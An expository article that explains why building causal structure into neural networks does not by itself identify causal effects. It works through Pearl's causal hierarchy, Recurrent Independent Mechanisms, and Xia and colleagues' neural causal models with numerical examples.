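# Causal inductive biases and causal identification: why an architecture built for causal structure does not prove that a model learned causes

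## What it means to favour causal structure and what it means to identify it

A causal inductive bias is a built-in preference, in a system that learns from data, for solutions structured like a causal model, with separate parts that each have few inputs and arrows that run from cause to effect. Causal identification is an argument that the data, together with some stated assumptions, leave only one possible answer to a causal question. Machine-learning researchers took up causal biases because they wanted neural networks that keep working when conditions change. Identification comes from statistics, econometrics and epidemiology, where people needed to know when they could work out the effect of a drug or a policy from ordinary records, without an experiment. Researchers now build networks around causal structure, but such a network has not necessarily found the real causes. It can fit its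 data perfectly and still have cause and effect the wrong way round, even with only two yes-or-no variables.

### Mechanisms, graphs and interventions

Suppose a disease of severity x produces a symptom of severity y. Pearl (2009), in the survey *Causal inference in statistics*, writes the relation as y = βx + u, where β is the strength of the effect and u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. The equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β, so the algebra alone does not rule out the reading that symptoms cause diseases. Pearl therefore treats the equation as an instruction to take x and u and set y accordingly.

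A structural causal model has one rule per variable, which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and some unobserved noise, plus a probability distribution for the noise. Each rule is called a mechanism and is assumed to stay the same when other parts of the system change. For example, a treatment that lowers X doesn't change the rule for Y. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a causal graph. Pearl points out that the assumptions in a graph lie in its missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from X to Y assumes that X has no direct influence on Y, while including one only allows for an influence, whose size must still be found from data.

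An intervention sets a variable from outside. Written do(X = x), it replaces the mechanism for X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses two dice to show how this differs from observing X. Someone rolls the dice and records only their sum, X, and their difference, Y. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference is 0. Now suppose the record-keeper writes down 2 for the sum whatever the dice show. This is do(X = 2), and it doesn't affect the dice, so the difference is still 0 one time in six. In symbols, P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1, while P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

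### What we see, what happens if we act, what would have happened

Bareinboim and colleagues also give an invented medical example, where the gap matters more. A quarter of patients have an unrecorded natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients usually develop hypertension, and doctors usually give a certain drug to patients with hypertension. The drug saves all resistant patients and kills all others. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

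In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, so the drug looks very effective.

If everybody is given the drug, only the resistant 25% survive. If nobody is given it, 40% survive. The drug looked good because resistance made people more likely both to get it and to live. Resistance is a hidden confounder, an unobserved common cause of two variables.

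A counterfactual concerns how a particular observed case would have gone had something been different and everything unobserved stayed the same. For patients who went untreated and died, the calculation finds which combinations of resistance and other noise could have produced that record, holds them fixed, switches the treatment and reruns the mechanisms. About 2% of these patients would have lived with the drug. Of those who went untreated and survived, only about 11% would have survived the drug. So the doctors were choosing their patients well, although the drug would do great harm if given to everyone. No trial could measure these two figures directly, since no patient can go through the same illness both with the drug and without it.

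Bareinboim and colleagues call the three activities seeing, doing and imagining. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) offers a rule of thumb for telling the last two apart: questions about interventions usually concern outcomes that have yet to happen, and counterfactual questions usually concern outcomes that already have. Evidence of one kind does not justify claims of the next kind, a rule that the causal hierarchy theorem proves for almost all structural causal models. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to apply this rule when they study the insides of language models.

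### Two models that agree on everything observable

The drug example relied on a hidden confounder. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Causal-Neural Connection*, give a smaller example that has none. X and Y are each 0 or 1. In one model X is a fair coin, and Y copies it except that one time in four, at random, the copy comes out flipped. In the other model Y is the fair coin and X is the noisy copy. As mechanisms, with ⊕ for the operation that flips a bit whenever the noise is 1:

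- **X causes Y:** X = U_X and Y = X ⊕ U_Y, with P(U_X = 1) = 1/2 and P(U_Y = 1) = 1/4.
- **Y causes X:** Y = U_Y and X = Y ⊕ U_X, with P(U_Y = 1) = 1/2 and P(U_X = 1) = 1/4.

Without intervention, both models give the same distribution over X and Y. Both variables are 1 in 3/8 of cases, both are 0 in another 3/8, and each of the two kinds of mismatch occurs in 1/8. X is 1 half the time, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = (3/8)/(1/2) = 3/4 in both models. The models are observationally equivalent, so more observational data would not distinguish them.

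Suppose we now set X to 1. If X causes Y, then Y = 1 ⊕ U_Y, which is 1 unless the noise flips it, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 3/4. If Y causes X, the intervention deletes the mechanism for X, but the mechanism for Y doesn't depend on X, so Y is still a fair coin and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2.

The models differ even more in their counterfactuals, such as what Y would have been with X at 0 in a case where both variables were 1. If X causes Y, the observation implies that U_Y was 0, so Y would certainly have been 0. If Y causes X, Y would certainly still have been 1.

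A neural network that learns to predict Y from X will correctly predict 3/4 in both worlds. Whether 3/4 is also the effect of setting X depends on which world the data came from.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Non-causal problems can also have solutions that fit the data equally well and disagree elsewhere. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider a function that takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. We learn that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(0) = 0, but 19^16 functions, about 288 quintillion, pass through those three points, and for each possible value of f(0), exactly one nineteenth of them give that value. One such function is the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, which gives f(0) = 9, and the data do not favour 0 over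 9.

An inductive bias is anything that makes a learning system prefer some solutions over others that fit its data equally well. Without one, a learner can do no better than chance on inputs it has not seen. A learner that starts with no bias cannot acquire one from earlier problems alone, because predicting what the next problem will be like is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to it.

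A neural network's inductive biases can come from its architecture. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filter at every position in an image, so it favours solutions that treat a shape alike wherever it appears. The training objective, optimisation method and choice of pretraining data also introduce biases, some of them unintended. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) propose adding causal biases, including preferences for high-level variables that play causal roles, for mechanisms that each depend on only a few variables, and for explaining a change in the data as an intervention on a small part of the system. One way to build in such preferences is to make a network from separate modules. Xia and colleagues impose a stricter constraint by using a fixed causal graph. Each variable has its own small network, which receives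 only the variable's parents in the graph and some noise.

Goyal and Bengio also describe inductive biases as "training data in disguise", meaning that more data can make up for a weak bias. That seems right for ordinary prediction, but it fails for causal questions when all the data are passive observations. Pearl notes that in Bayesian statistics the influence of a prior belief about a statistical parameter tends to fade as the sample grows, whereas the influence of a causal assumption stays substantial however large the sample gets. In the two-variable example, a learner biased towards X → Y will give 3/4 after a thousand rows and after ten billion, and a learner with the opposite bias will give 1/2 in both cases.

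### When the answer is fixed

Let Q be a causal query, D the data, and 𝓜 the class of all models that the assumptions allow. Then D and 𝓜 identify Q if

Q(M₁) = Q(M₂) for every M₁ and M₂ in 𝓜 that fit D.

This is Pearl's definition in slightly different notation. Fitting D here means reproducing the whole distribution behind the data, so there is no sampling error. D may include data from experiments. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* notes that two models that agree on D but disagree on Q are enough to disprove identification.

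Let Q be P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) and D be the passive observations from the coin example. If 𝓜 contains every structural causal model of X and Y, Q is not identifiable, as the two models above show. If 𝓜 contains only models in which X causes Y and the two noise terms are independent, every model in it that fits D gives Q = 3/4, so Q is identifiable.

Suppose we keep the arrow from X to Y but allow a hidden confounder. Setting X to 1 changes nothing in the half of cases where X was already 1, and cases where both X and Y were 1 make up 3/8 of the total. In the other half, X was 0, and the data don't show what Y would have been if X had been 1. Depending on the confounder, Y could have been 1 in all of those cases or in none. So Q can lie anywhere from 3/8 to 7/8, even though we know the direction of the arrow. A randomised experiment on X would measure Q directly, without requiring a graph.

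An effect can sometimes be identified despite hidden confounders. In the drug example, the analyst can identify the effect from the records if they include hypertension and if the analyst can assume that doctors responded to nothing else connected with survival. The analyst compares treated with untreated patients within each hypertension group, then averages the results across groups, weighting each group by its share of the population. This gives the correct 25% and 40%, even though resistance is still unmeasured.

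Bareinboim (2025) describes identification as an engine that takes in a query, a set of assumptions and some data, and returns whether the query can be computed from them. The assumptions can be false. An analyst who assumes X → Y when Y causes X gets a unique but wrong answer, 3/4. Pearl's general principle is that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) states that methods that ignore identification give biased estimates of causal effects even with large amounts of data.

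### Design, behaviour and identification

Three claims about a network with a causal design are easily confused. The first is that the design encourages causal organisation. This claim concerns the architecture and the training objective, so an engineer can argue for it before any data arrive. The second is that the trained model behaves causally, meaning that its predictions match the outcomes when somebody intervenes in the world or in a simulator. Accuracy on passive data does not establish this. Joshi and colleagues make the same complaint about interpretability research, where researchers often treat the ability to read a concept off a network's activity as evidence that the concept controls the output. The third claim is that the data and assumptions determine the causal answer. Inspecting a single trained network cannot show this, because the claim is about all the rival models that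 fit the data equally well.

A network can have a causal design and give the right answer without having identified a causal effect. Suppose a network is built with an arrow from X to Y and trained on the coin data. If X does cause Y, the network also answers the intervention question correctly. But if the arrow was a guess, nothing has been identified, because the same network would have given the same 3/4 in the world where the true answer is 1/2. Nor is a causal design necessary for a correct answer, since an ordinary regression gives the right effect whenever X causes Y and nothing confounds them.

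*InfluenceField* (2026) presents a world model (a learned model that predicts how an environment changes) and is more careful than most papers about this distinction. Its controls attribute 4.8 points of the improvement over a baseline to a conventional network block of matching size, 2.3 points, the smallest share, to the causal architecture, and 6.0 points to training objectives that reward causal consistency. A further control replaced the learned causal directions, after training, with reversed, symmetrical or random ones. *InfluenceField* concludes that the model uses the specific directions it learned, and tests separately whether those directions are correct.

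Researchers disagree about how much importance to give architecture, identification and performance. On the architecture view, Goyal and Bengio argue that more data and computing power are not enough and that networks need further biases, including causal ones. On the identification view, which rests on results like those of Xia and colleagues, neither a model's design nor its accuracy justifies a causal claim until someone has shown that the data and assumptions allow only one answer. On the competence view, a system that performs well across a wide enough range of changed conditions must already have learned a causal model, whatever its designers built in.

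## The case for building causal structure into networks

The case for building causal structure into networks rests on the assumption that the world consists of largely separate processes and that most changes affect only a few of them. If that is right, a network whose parts match those processes could keep most of what it has learned when conditions change. Yoshua Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf, Anirudh Goyal and their colleagues developed this case, mostly between 2017 and 2022.

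### Independent mechanisms

Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, explain the idea with weather stations. Altitude A affects average temperature T. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different heights, so the joint distribution P(A, T) differs between them. The physics is the same, though, so a given altitude should go with about the same temperature in both countries. We can split the joint distribution in two ways:

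P(A, T) = P(A) P(T | A) = P(T) P(A | T)

Both splits are correct in each country. When we move from one country to another, we have to replace P(A) in the first split but can keep P(T | A). In the second split we have to replace both P(T) and P(A | T), because how high a mild station is likely to be depends on how many high stations the country has.

With more variables and no hidden confounders, the causal split is:

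P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Each factor describes one mechanism. The independent causal mechanisms principle holds that these mechanisms neither influence nor inform one another. Changing one leaves the others as they were, and knowing all but one tells us nothing about the last. The variables themselves can still be strongly correlated, as altitude and temperature are. Schölkopf and colleagues define "inform" precisely in terms of data compression. If we write each mechanism as a string of bits, compressing the strings together should save no space over compressing them separately.

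They derive the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis from this principle. Under this hypothesis, a small change in a distribution usually alters only a few of the causal factors, but tends to alter many or all of the factors in a non-causal split. This is a hypothesis about the world, and the mathematics does not rule out a change that alters many mechanisms at once.

### Why matching parts should adapt faster

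In the earlier example, X is a fair coin and Y is a copy of X that is flipped a quarter of the time. A model with the correct arrow, from X to Y, stores P(X = 1) and the two conditional probabilities for Y given X. A model with the arrow reversed stores P(Y = 1) and the two conditional probabilities for X given Y. Both fit the original data perfectly.

Now consider two possible changes. In one, somebody loads coin X so that it lands on 1 nine times in ten. In the other, somebody replaces the mechanism for Y with a loaded coin of the same kind, unconnected to X. The models then need these numbers:

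| | Originally | After loading X | After replacing Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct model:** P(X = 1) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| **Reversed model:** P(Y = 1) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| P(X = 1 given Y = 1) | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| P(X = 1 given Y = 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

After X is loaded, the correct model must relearn one number and the reversed model three. Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) give the general count in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*. If each variable has N possible values and only the distribution of the cause changes, the correct model must relearn N − 1 parameters and the reversed model N² − 1. For ten values, that is 9 against 99. Further training mostly leaves the correct model's other parameters unchanged, because the updates to them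 are zero on average.

Bengio and colleagues simulated the ten-value case 10,000 times. The correct model adapted faster than the reversed model after the cause changed. The gap was widest in the first 10 to 20 examples, and the reversed model eventually caught up. They proposed using adaptation speed as a test of causal direction, with the faster model's arrow taken to be the right one.

The last column of the table shows a weakness in the argument. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that the speed of training depends mainly on how far the parameters have to move, so counting them is not enough. In the coin example, we can measure that distance by adding up the squared changes in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Loading X gives 4.8 for the correct model and 10.4 for the reversed one. Replacing Y gives 12.1 and 7.2, so the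 reversed model's parameters have less far to move.

Le Priol and colleagues prove that by this kind of measure a change to the cause always favours the correct model, by a factor of at least the number of values. A change to the effect can favour either model. In one set of simulations, with 20 values per variable, the reversed model adapted faster after changes to the effect, though the correct model was still faster on a balanced average of both kinds of change. When they generated the distributions differently, the correct model had only a slight advantage after changes to the cause and none after changes to the effect. The speed test is therefore a safe guide to direction only when we have reason to think that the change was to the cause.

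Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models*, tested models on larger simulated systems, with 10 or 20 variables. Every model had one small network per variable. In some models, each network received all the other variables as input. In others, it received only its variable's true causes, only its effects, or both. The models then had to predict each variable after interventions that were not in the training data.

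When training data were scarce, models with restricted inputs predicted better than unrestricted ones. The models that used both causes and effects had the best average scores, because an effect is a useful clue to its cause unless an intervention has changed it. When an intervention had set one of those effects, the models that relied on it could fail badly, while the purely causal models still predicted well. After some further training on the new conditions, all the restricted models adapted much faster than the unrestricted ones, and the causal models were only slightly faster than the other restricted ones. Most of the gain in speed therefore came from having few connections, and getting the causal directions right mattered more for avoiding particular large errors.

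### The programme of Goyal and Bengio

In all these experiments the researchers told the learner what the variables were. A robot with a camera gets only pixels and has to work out for itself that there are balls and walls. Goyal and Bengio have this harder problem in mind, and they take many of their proposed biases from the way people talk. "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground" relates very few variables and still makes a strong prediction. A rule that predicts one pixel that well from three others is very hard to find. People can also often explain what has changed in a single sentence. Goyal and Bengio take both observations as clues that, among the variables we have words for, dependencies are sparse and changes are local.

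They also want a network to learn general rules that it can apply to any suitable object, just as the same laws of motion apply to two balls of different colours. They want explanations to use short causal chains, and they want the network to learn stable facts slowly and recent changes quickly. They write that it is mostly an open question how to combine all this efficiently in one system. They also expect good biases to matter less on very large datasets, so they recommend testing them where the learner gets few examples of the new conditions.

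### Recurrent Independent Mechanisms

In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal, Lamb and colleagues (2019) built several of these ideas into a recurrent network. Such a network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory, called its state, from each step to the next. In an ordinary recurrent network, every unit of the state can affect every other, so for the network to represent six unrelated processes of equal size, training would have to set five-sixths of those connections to exactly zero. Goyal and colleagues instead start with separate modules, called RIMs, each with its own state and parameters.

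The modules compete for input, an idea from earlier work on images. In *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017), Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues trained small networks that competed for transformed images until each specialised in undoing some of the transformations. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) calls the search for independent mechanisms "a sensible inductive bias" and presents the recurrent version as the next step.

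At each time step the network does the following:

1. Each module computes a query, a list of numbers that depends on its current state. The network compares the query with each element of the input and with an extra, empty element. The better an element matches, the more weight it has in what the module reads. This weighting is called attention.
2. The network ranks the modules by how little weight they gave to the empty element, and activates the top k, for instance four out of six.
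3. Each active module updates its state from what it has read, using its own parameters. The inactive modules keep their states unchanged.
4. Each active module reads from the states of all the modules, including the inactive ones, through a second round of attention, and adds the result to its own state.

Training adjusts all the parameters together to reduce the error on the task. The designers do not assign a function to any module or supply a causal graph.

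The copying task gives the cleanest comparison. The network reads ten digits, waits through a run of blanks and then must reproduce the digits. All the networks learned to do this with zero error in training, when the wait lasted 50 steps. When the wait lasted 200 steps in testing, the RIMs' error stayed at zero, but the error rose to 3.56 for an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) of the same size and to 0.54 for a transformer, the attention-based design behind today's language models.

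In another task the networks read images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. They trained on images of 14 × 14 pixels and then had to classify larger ones. The percentages correct were:

| Network | 16 × 16 | 19 × 19 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIMs, 4 of 6 active | 90.0 | 73.4 | 38.1 |
| RIMs, 5 of 6 active | 88.3 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| RIMs, all 6 active | 85.5 | 56.2 | 30.9 |
| LSTM | 84.5 | 52.2 | 21.9 |
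| Transformer | 91.2 | 51.6 | 22.9 |

The advantage is large with four active modules but disappears with five, so the result depends considerably on this setting. The number of active modules also mattered for a simulated running animal. When Goyal and colleagues added noise to its joints, the LSTM's reward fell from 5,400 to 2,500. The modular network's reward fell only from 5,300 to 3,800 with three of its six modules active. With all six active, its reward fell to 2,700, close to the LSTM's.

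Most of the other tests gave similar results. After training on videos of four bouncing balls, RIMs predicted the motion of six to eight balls better than an LSTM did, and doubling the LSTM's size made little difference. On Atari video games, replacing the LSTM in a game-playing agent with RIMs raised most scores. The score in Demon Attack rose from about 26,000 to 230,000, though the score in Kangaroo fell from 13,000 to 1,800. The Atari scores show that the agents learned well, but they are weaker evidence of how RIMs handle changed conditions, because the agents were playing the games they had trained on.

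In one control experiment on the copying task, a single module with no competition for input had an error of only 0.2 on the long wait. Most of the improvement over the LSTM on that task therefore did not require separate modules.

### What became of the approach

In *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mittal, Lamb and colleagues (2020) stacked RIMs in layers so that higher layers could influence lower ones. They reported improvements in language modelling and video prediction, among other tasks. In *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Madan, Ke and colleagues (2021) tried the two speeds of learning, updating the active modules often and the attention parameters slowly, over longer stretches of experience.

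Their agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. After training only on the easiest version of the task, agents using the two-speed method succeeded 47% of the time on the hardest version, which had larger rooms, compared with 19% for an LSTM and 2% for ordinary RIMs. In this test, then, modules helped only when they were trained with the two-speed method.

RIMs did not become a standard part of large AI systems. The leading language models of 2025 and 2026 are mostly transformers trained on enormous amounts of data. This approach is closer to scaling up, which Goyal and Bengio had named as another possible route. Like RIMs, many of these models activate only a few of their parts at a time, a design called a mixture of experts, but they do so mainly to save computation.

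Some researchers still build causal structure into networks, as in the 2026 world model *InfluenceField*. A milder restriction limits how far back a transformer can attend when it predicts planetary orbits.

### What better generalisation is evidence for

Goyal and colleagues claimed "remarkably improved generalization" on tasks where some factors differ between training and testing. They hoped that the modules would reflect the dynamics of the environment, but they did not claim to have recovered the true causal graph. They noted that they used the word "mechanism" both for processes in the world and for modules in the network. Their argument that competition makes the modules independent depends on the assumption that independent processes produced the training data. Even if that is true, separate tests are needed to show that each module matches one of those processes. Goyal and Bengio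 stated that identifying the true graph generally requires data from interventions.

The results still count in favour of the bias. On the copying task, all the networks fitted the training data perfectly, so the differences at 200 steps came from their inductive biases. For someone who wants to predict the motion of eight balls after seeing only four, better predictions may be all that matters, whether or not any module represents a ball.

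Good generalisation also gives some support to the assumption behind the design, that the world consists of largely separate processes. If it does, networks that keep those processes separate should cope better with change, and in many of these tests they did. The support is modest because non-causal models can cope with many of the same changes, as the models that used both causes and effects did in the experiments of Scherrer and colleagues.

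## Why fitting the data does not fix the causal answer

Xia and colleagues proved that a neural network trained on enough data from a causal system need not become a copy of that system, even though a large enough network can approximate practically any function. Some networks do copy the system exactly, but others fit the same observations and give different answers about interventions. Passive data provide no basis for choosing the copy over these others.

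The proof came from Elias Bareinboim's laboratory at Columbia University, with Bengio as a co-author. Xia and colleagues use the causal graph as an inductive bias themselves, and they work out when such a bias justifies a causal conclusion.

### Networks that can represent any causal model

Neural causal models are structural causal models with a neural network for each mechanism. The noise inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. If two networks receive the same random number, that number acts as a hidden confounder. To intervene on X, we replace the network for X with a constant and run the others as before. Most generative models can produce more data like their training data, but they don't support this operation because they have no separate mechanism for X that we could replace.

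The expressiveness theorem states that for every structural causal model, some neural causal model gives the same answers to all observational, interventional and counterfactual questions. It covers variables with finitely many values and graphs without loops. The proof relies on the fact that a binary variable Y can respond to a binary cause X in only four ways: it can be always 0, always 1, the same as X or the opposite of X. The unobserved factors, however complicated, only select one of these responses in each case. So we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into stretches, one for each combination of responses across the variables, with each stretch's length equal to the combination's probability. A network can detect which stretch a uniformly random number falls in and produce the matching responses.

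### One set of records, four answers

Xia and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study of diet and blood pressure. D = 1 means a diet high in vegetables, and B = 1 means high blood pressure. The true mechanisms, with ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", are:

- D = ¬U_D ∧ ¬U_DB
- B = ((¬D ⊕ U_B1) ∨ U_DB) ⊕ U_B2

Each of the four noise terms is 1 a quarter of the time, independently of the others. U_DB appears in both equations, so it is a hidden confounder. It keeps people off vegetables and also tends to raise their blood pressure. The sixteen combinations of noise reduce to six kinds of people:

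| People in every 256 | Actual diet | High blood pressure if on vegetables? | High blood pressure if off vegetables? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Few vegetables | No | No |
| 18 | Few vegetables | Yes | No |
| 30 | Few vegetables | No | Yes |
| 48 | Few vegetables | Yes | Yes |
| 54 | Many vegetables | Yes | No |
| 90 | Many vegetables | No | Yes |

A neural causal model with six stretches of these lengths matches the truth on every question. If everybody ate many vegetables, 18 + 48 + 54 = 120 people in 256 would have high blood pressure, so P(B = 1 | do(D = 1)) = 0.469. If nobody did, the figure would be 168 in 256, or 0.656, so the diet lowers the risk of high blood pressure.

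But we had to know the six numbers to build that network. A researcher with ordinary records sees only what people ate and their blood pressure. Of the 112 people who eat few vegetables, 34 have normal blood pressure and 78 have high blood pressure. Of the 144 who eat many, 90 have normal blood pressure and 54 have high blood pressure. The researcher can't see how the 34 divide into 16 and 18, or how the 78 divide into 30 and 48.

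Xia and colleagues construct four networks that all reproduce these records exactly:

| Network | P(B = 1) if nobody eats many vegetables | P(B = 1) if everybody does |
|---|---|---|
| Diet affects blood pressure, no hidden confounder | 0.696 | 0.375 |
| Blood pressure affects diet | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| Diet affects blood pressure, hidden confounder, highest answer | 0.305 | 0.648 |
| Diet affects blood pressure, hidden confounder, lowest answer | 0.305 | 0.211 |
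| *Truth* | *0.656* | *0.469* |

The network without a confounder applies the observed rate among vegetable eaters, 54 in 144, to everybody. In the reversed network, changing the diet has no effect on blood pressure, so the overall rate stays at 132 in 256. The answer is highest, at (54 + 112)/256, when all 112 people who eat few vegetables would have high blood pressure if they ate many. It is lowest, at 54/256, when none of them would.

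Depending on which of the four networks the researcher trained, the estimated effect of vegetables on blood pressure is beneficial, zero or harmful. None of the four estimates is correct.

Now suppose a doctor supplies the correct causal graph, in which diet affects blood pressure and an unobserved factor may affect both. This rules out only the reversed network. The network without a confounder remains possible because the graph allows for a confounder but does not require one. The answer could still lie anywhere from 0.211 to 0.648.

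### What "measure zero" means

The neural causal hierarchy theorem extends this example to nearly all causal models. Observational data alone would be enough to answer questions about interventions if every neural causal model that reproduced the true model's observations gave the same answers. The theorem states that the set of true models for which this happens has measure zero. The same is true for counterfactual questions, even when the data include every possible experiment.

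Measure is a general term for length, area or volume. We can write a causal model of diet and blood pressure as a list of probabilities, one for each kind of person, and treat the list as a point in space. A set of models has measure zero if it takes up no volume in that space. For example, a line drawn across a square contains infinitely many points but has no area, and a dart thrown at random has zero probability of hitting it.

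Even if real mechanisms are unusually simple rather than randomly drawn, they can still have many rivals that fit the same data, so they need not belong to the exceptional set of models that have none. The model in which Y is a noisy copy of a fair coin X is about as simple as a causal model can be, yet its data fit the reversed model equally well. Simplicity would help only a learner that started with a correct assumption about what kind of simplicity to expect.

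*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves a version of the theorem that uses a different mathematical notion of a negligible set, which answers the possible objection that the result depends on how we measure volume. It also shows that any assumption that would generally let researchers infer counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones must be statistically unverifiable.

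Conversely, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that knowing the results of interventions does not generally determine what a passive observer would see. In the invented drug example, a trial would not show the 74% survival rate among patients whom doctors chose to treat, because that rate depends on how doctors choose.

The theorem applies to learners with no assumptions about causal structure. It does not rule out learning causal effects from observational data when a researcher supplies such assumptions.

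### How measuring sodium settles the answer

Suppose the researcher also records each person's sodium intake, S, and knows that diet affects blood pressure only through sodium. The hidden factor still affects both diet and blood pressure, but it does not affect sodium directly, and no other unobserved factor links sodium to either of them. The records now look like this:

| Diet | Sodium | People | With high blood pressure |
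|---|---|---|---|
| Few vegetables | Low | 28 | 15 |
| Few vegetables | High | 84 | 63 |
| Many vegetables | Low | 108 | 27 |
| Many vegetables | High | 36 | 27 |

The totals for diet and blood pressure are the same as before. The effect is now identifiable, and we can calculate it in three steps:

1. **From diet to sodium.** Nothing unobserved affects both, so the records show the effect directly. Of the 144 people who eat many vegetables, 36 have high sodium. If everybody ate many vegetables, a quarter would have high sodium.
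2. **From sodium to blood pressure.** The hidden factor can influence sodium only by way of diet, so we compare people within each diet group and weight the groups by size. With low sodium, the rate of high blood pressure is (15/28)(112/256) + (27/108)(144/256) = 0.375. With high sodium, it is (63/84)(112/256) + (27/36)(144/256) = 0.75.
3. **Both together.** P(B = 1 | do(D = 1)) = ¾ × 0.375 + ¼ × 0.75 = 0.469.

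This is the true value, although nobody has measured the confounder. The method is called front-door adjustment.

We don't need such a formula if we use a neural causal model with this graph. Once the model reproduces the records, we can set D to 1, run the networks and read off 0.469. Xia and colleagues give an example of such a model that differs from the true one. It has two random inputs instead of four noise terms, and its mechanisms use different functions. It still returns 0.469, as does every other model that has this graph and reproduces the records. We can therefore identify an effect without recovering the true mechanisms or the unobserved quantities behind them.

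### How a bias produces false agreement

Identification means that all the allowed models that fit the data give the same causal answer. Agreement among models does not by itself show identification, because we can also get agreement by excluding the models that would have disagreed.

A researcher analyzing the records without sodium might use software that allows only models in which diet affects blood pressure and no hidden factor affects both. Every such model that fits the records gives 0.375, but the true value is 0.469, so training a thousand of them from different starting points would not reveal the error. In models without hidden confounders, every question about an intervention has a single answer once the graph and the observations are fixed. An identification check that considers only these models can never fail, so passing it is no evidence that the effect is identified. Xia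 and colleagues note that most earlier work on neural structural causal models assumed there were no hidden confounders.

Restricting the functions can have the same effect, even in models that allow a hidden confounder. Xia and colleagues consider a class with very few parameters, which an engineer might choose because it is easy to train. For two variables, it amounts to B = D ⊕ noise, where the noise may be related to diet. In every such model, changing a person's diet changes their blood pressure. Of the people in the diet records who eat few vegetables, the 34 with normal blood pressure would therefore all have high blood pressure if they ate more, and the 78 with high blood pressure would all have normal blood pressure. Every model that fits the data then gives the answer (34 + 54)/256 = 0.344. They would give the same answer even if diet had no effect, in which case the right answer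 would be 0.516.

Neural causal models avoid this second kind of false agreement because their functions are flexible enough. Xia and colleagues prove that an effect is identifiable among the neural causal models with a given graph exactly when it is identifiable among all structural causal models with that graph. The proof assumes that every combination of values sometimes occurs in the data. If the graph is wrong, the causal answer can still be wrong.

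### Training two networks to disagree

Infinitely many networks fit any given records, so nobody can compare them all. Xia and colleagues compare only the two most extreme ones:

1. Build two neural causal models with the same graph.
2. Train one to fit the data while making the effect as large as possible, and the other to fit the data while making it as small as possible.
3. During training, gradually reduce the weight on the size of the effect, so that by the end almost all the pressure is to fit the data.
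4. Compare the two answers. If they differ by less than a chosen threshold, report the effect as identifiable and return its value. Otherwise, report that it is not identifiable.

Let q be a model's value for P(y | do(x)) and L its average log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the data. The maximising network minimises −L − λ log q, and the minimising network minimises −L − λ log(1 − q). In the experiments, the weight λ fell from 1 to 0.001.

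With unlimited data and perfect training, the procedure always gives the correct verdict. The two networks would end at 0.648 and 0.211 on the diet records alone, but both would end at 0.469 with sodium and its graph added.

Xia and colleagues tested the procedure on eight small graphs. The effect of X on Y is identifiable in four of them. For each graph, they generated 20 random causal models, drew 10,000 rows of data from each model, and trained the pair of networks four times on every dataset. They measured the effect as the difference between P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)).

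The gap between the networks grew quickly and stayed wide when the effect was not identifiable. When the effect was identifiable, the gap shrank slowly towards zero, and most gaps were below 0.03 by the end of training. The procedure detected non-identifiable effects reliably throughout training, and without error for two of the graphs. One of those two has the same structure as the diet example without sodium. Accuracy on identifiable effects started lower and improved during training.

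A second experiment, on the four identifiable graphs, compared a neural causal model with an ordinary network that treated P(y | x) as if it were P(y | do(x)). The datasets ranged from a thousand rows to a million. Both networks fitted the observations better as the data grew, but the ordinary network estimated the effect correctly on only one graph, where P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) are equal. On the other three, more data did not correct its estimate. The neural causal model did about as well as a leading statistical method for estimating causal effects.

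These simulations used only a handful of yes-or-no variables, and the correct graph was given as an input. Researchers must also judge how small a gap is small enough. Xia and colleagues suggest setting this threshold using graphs for which the right verdict is already known. If the two networks fail to reach their extremes, they may agree even when the effect is not identifiable. For this reason, Xia and colleagues also suggest a hybrid that uses exact symbolic rules (Pearl's do-calculus) to determine from the graph whether the effect is identifiable, then a neural causal model to estimate it.

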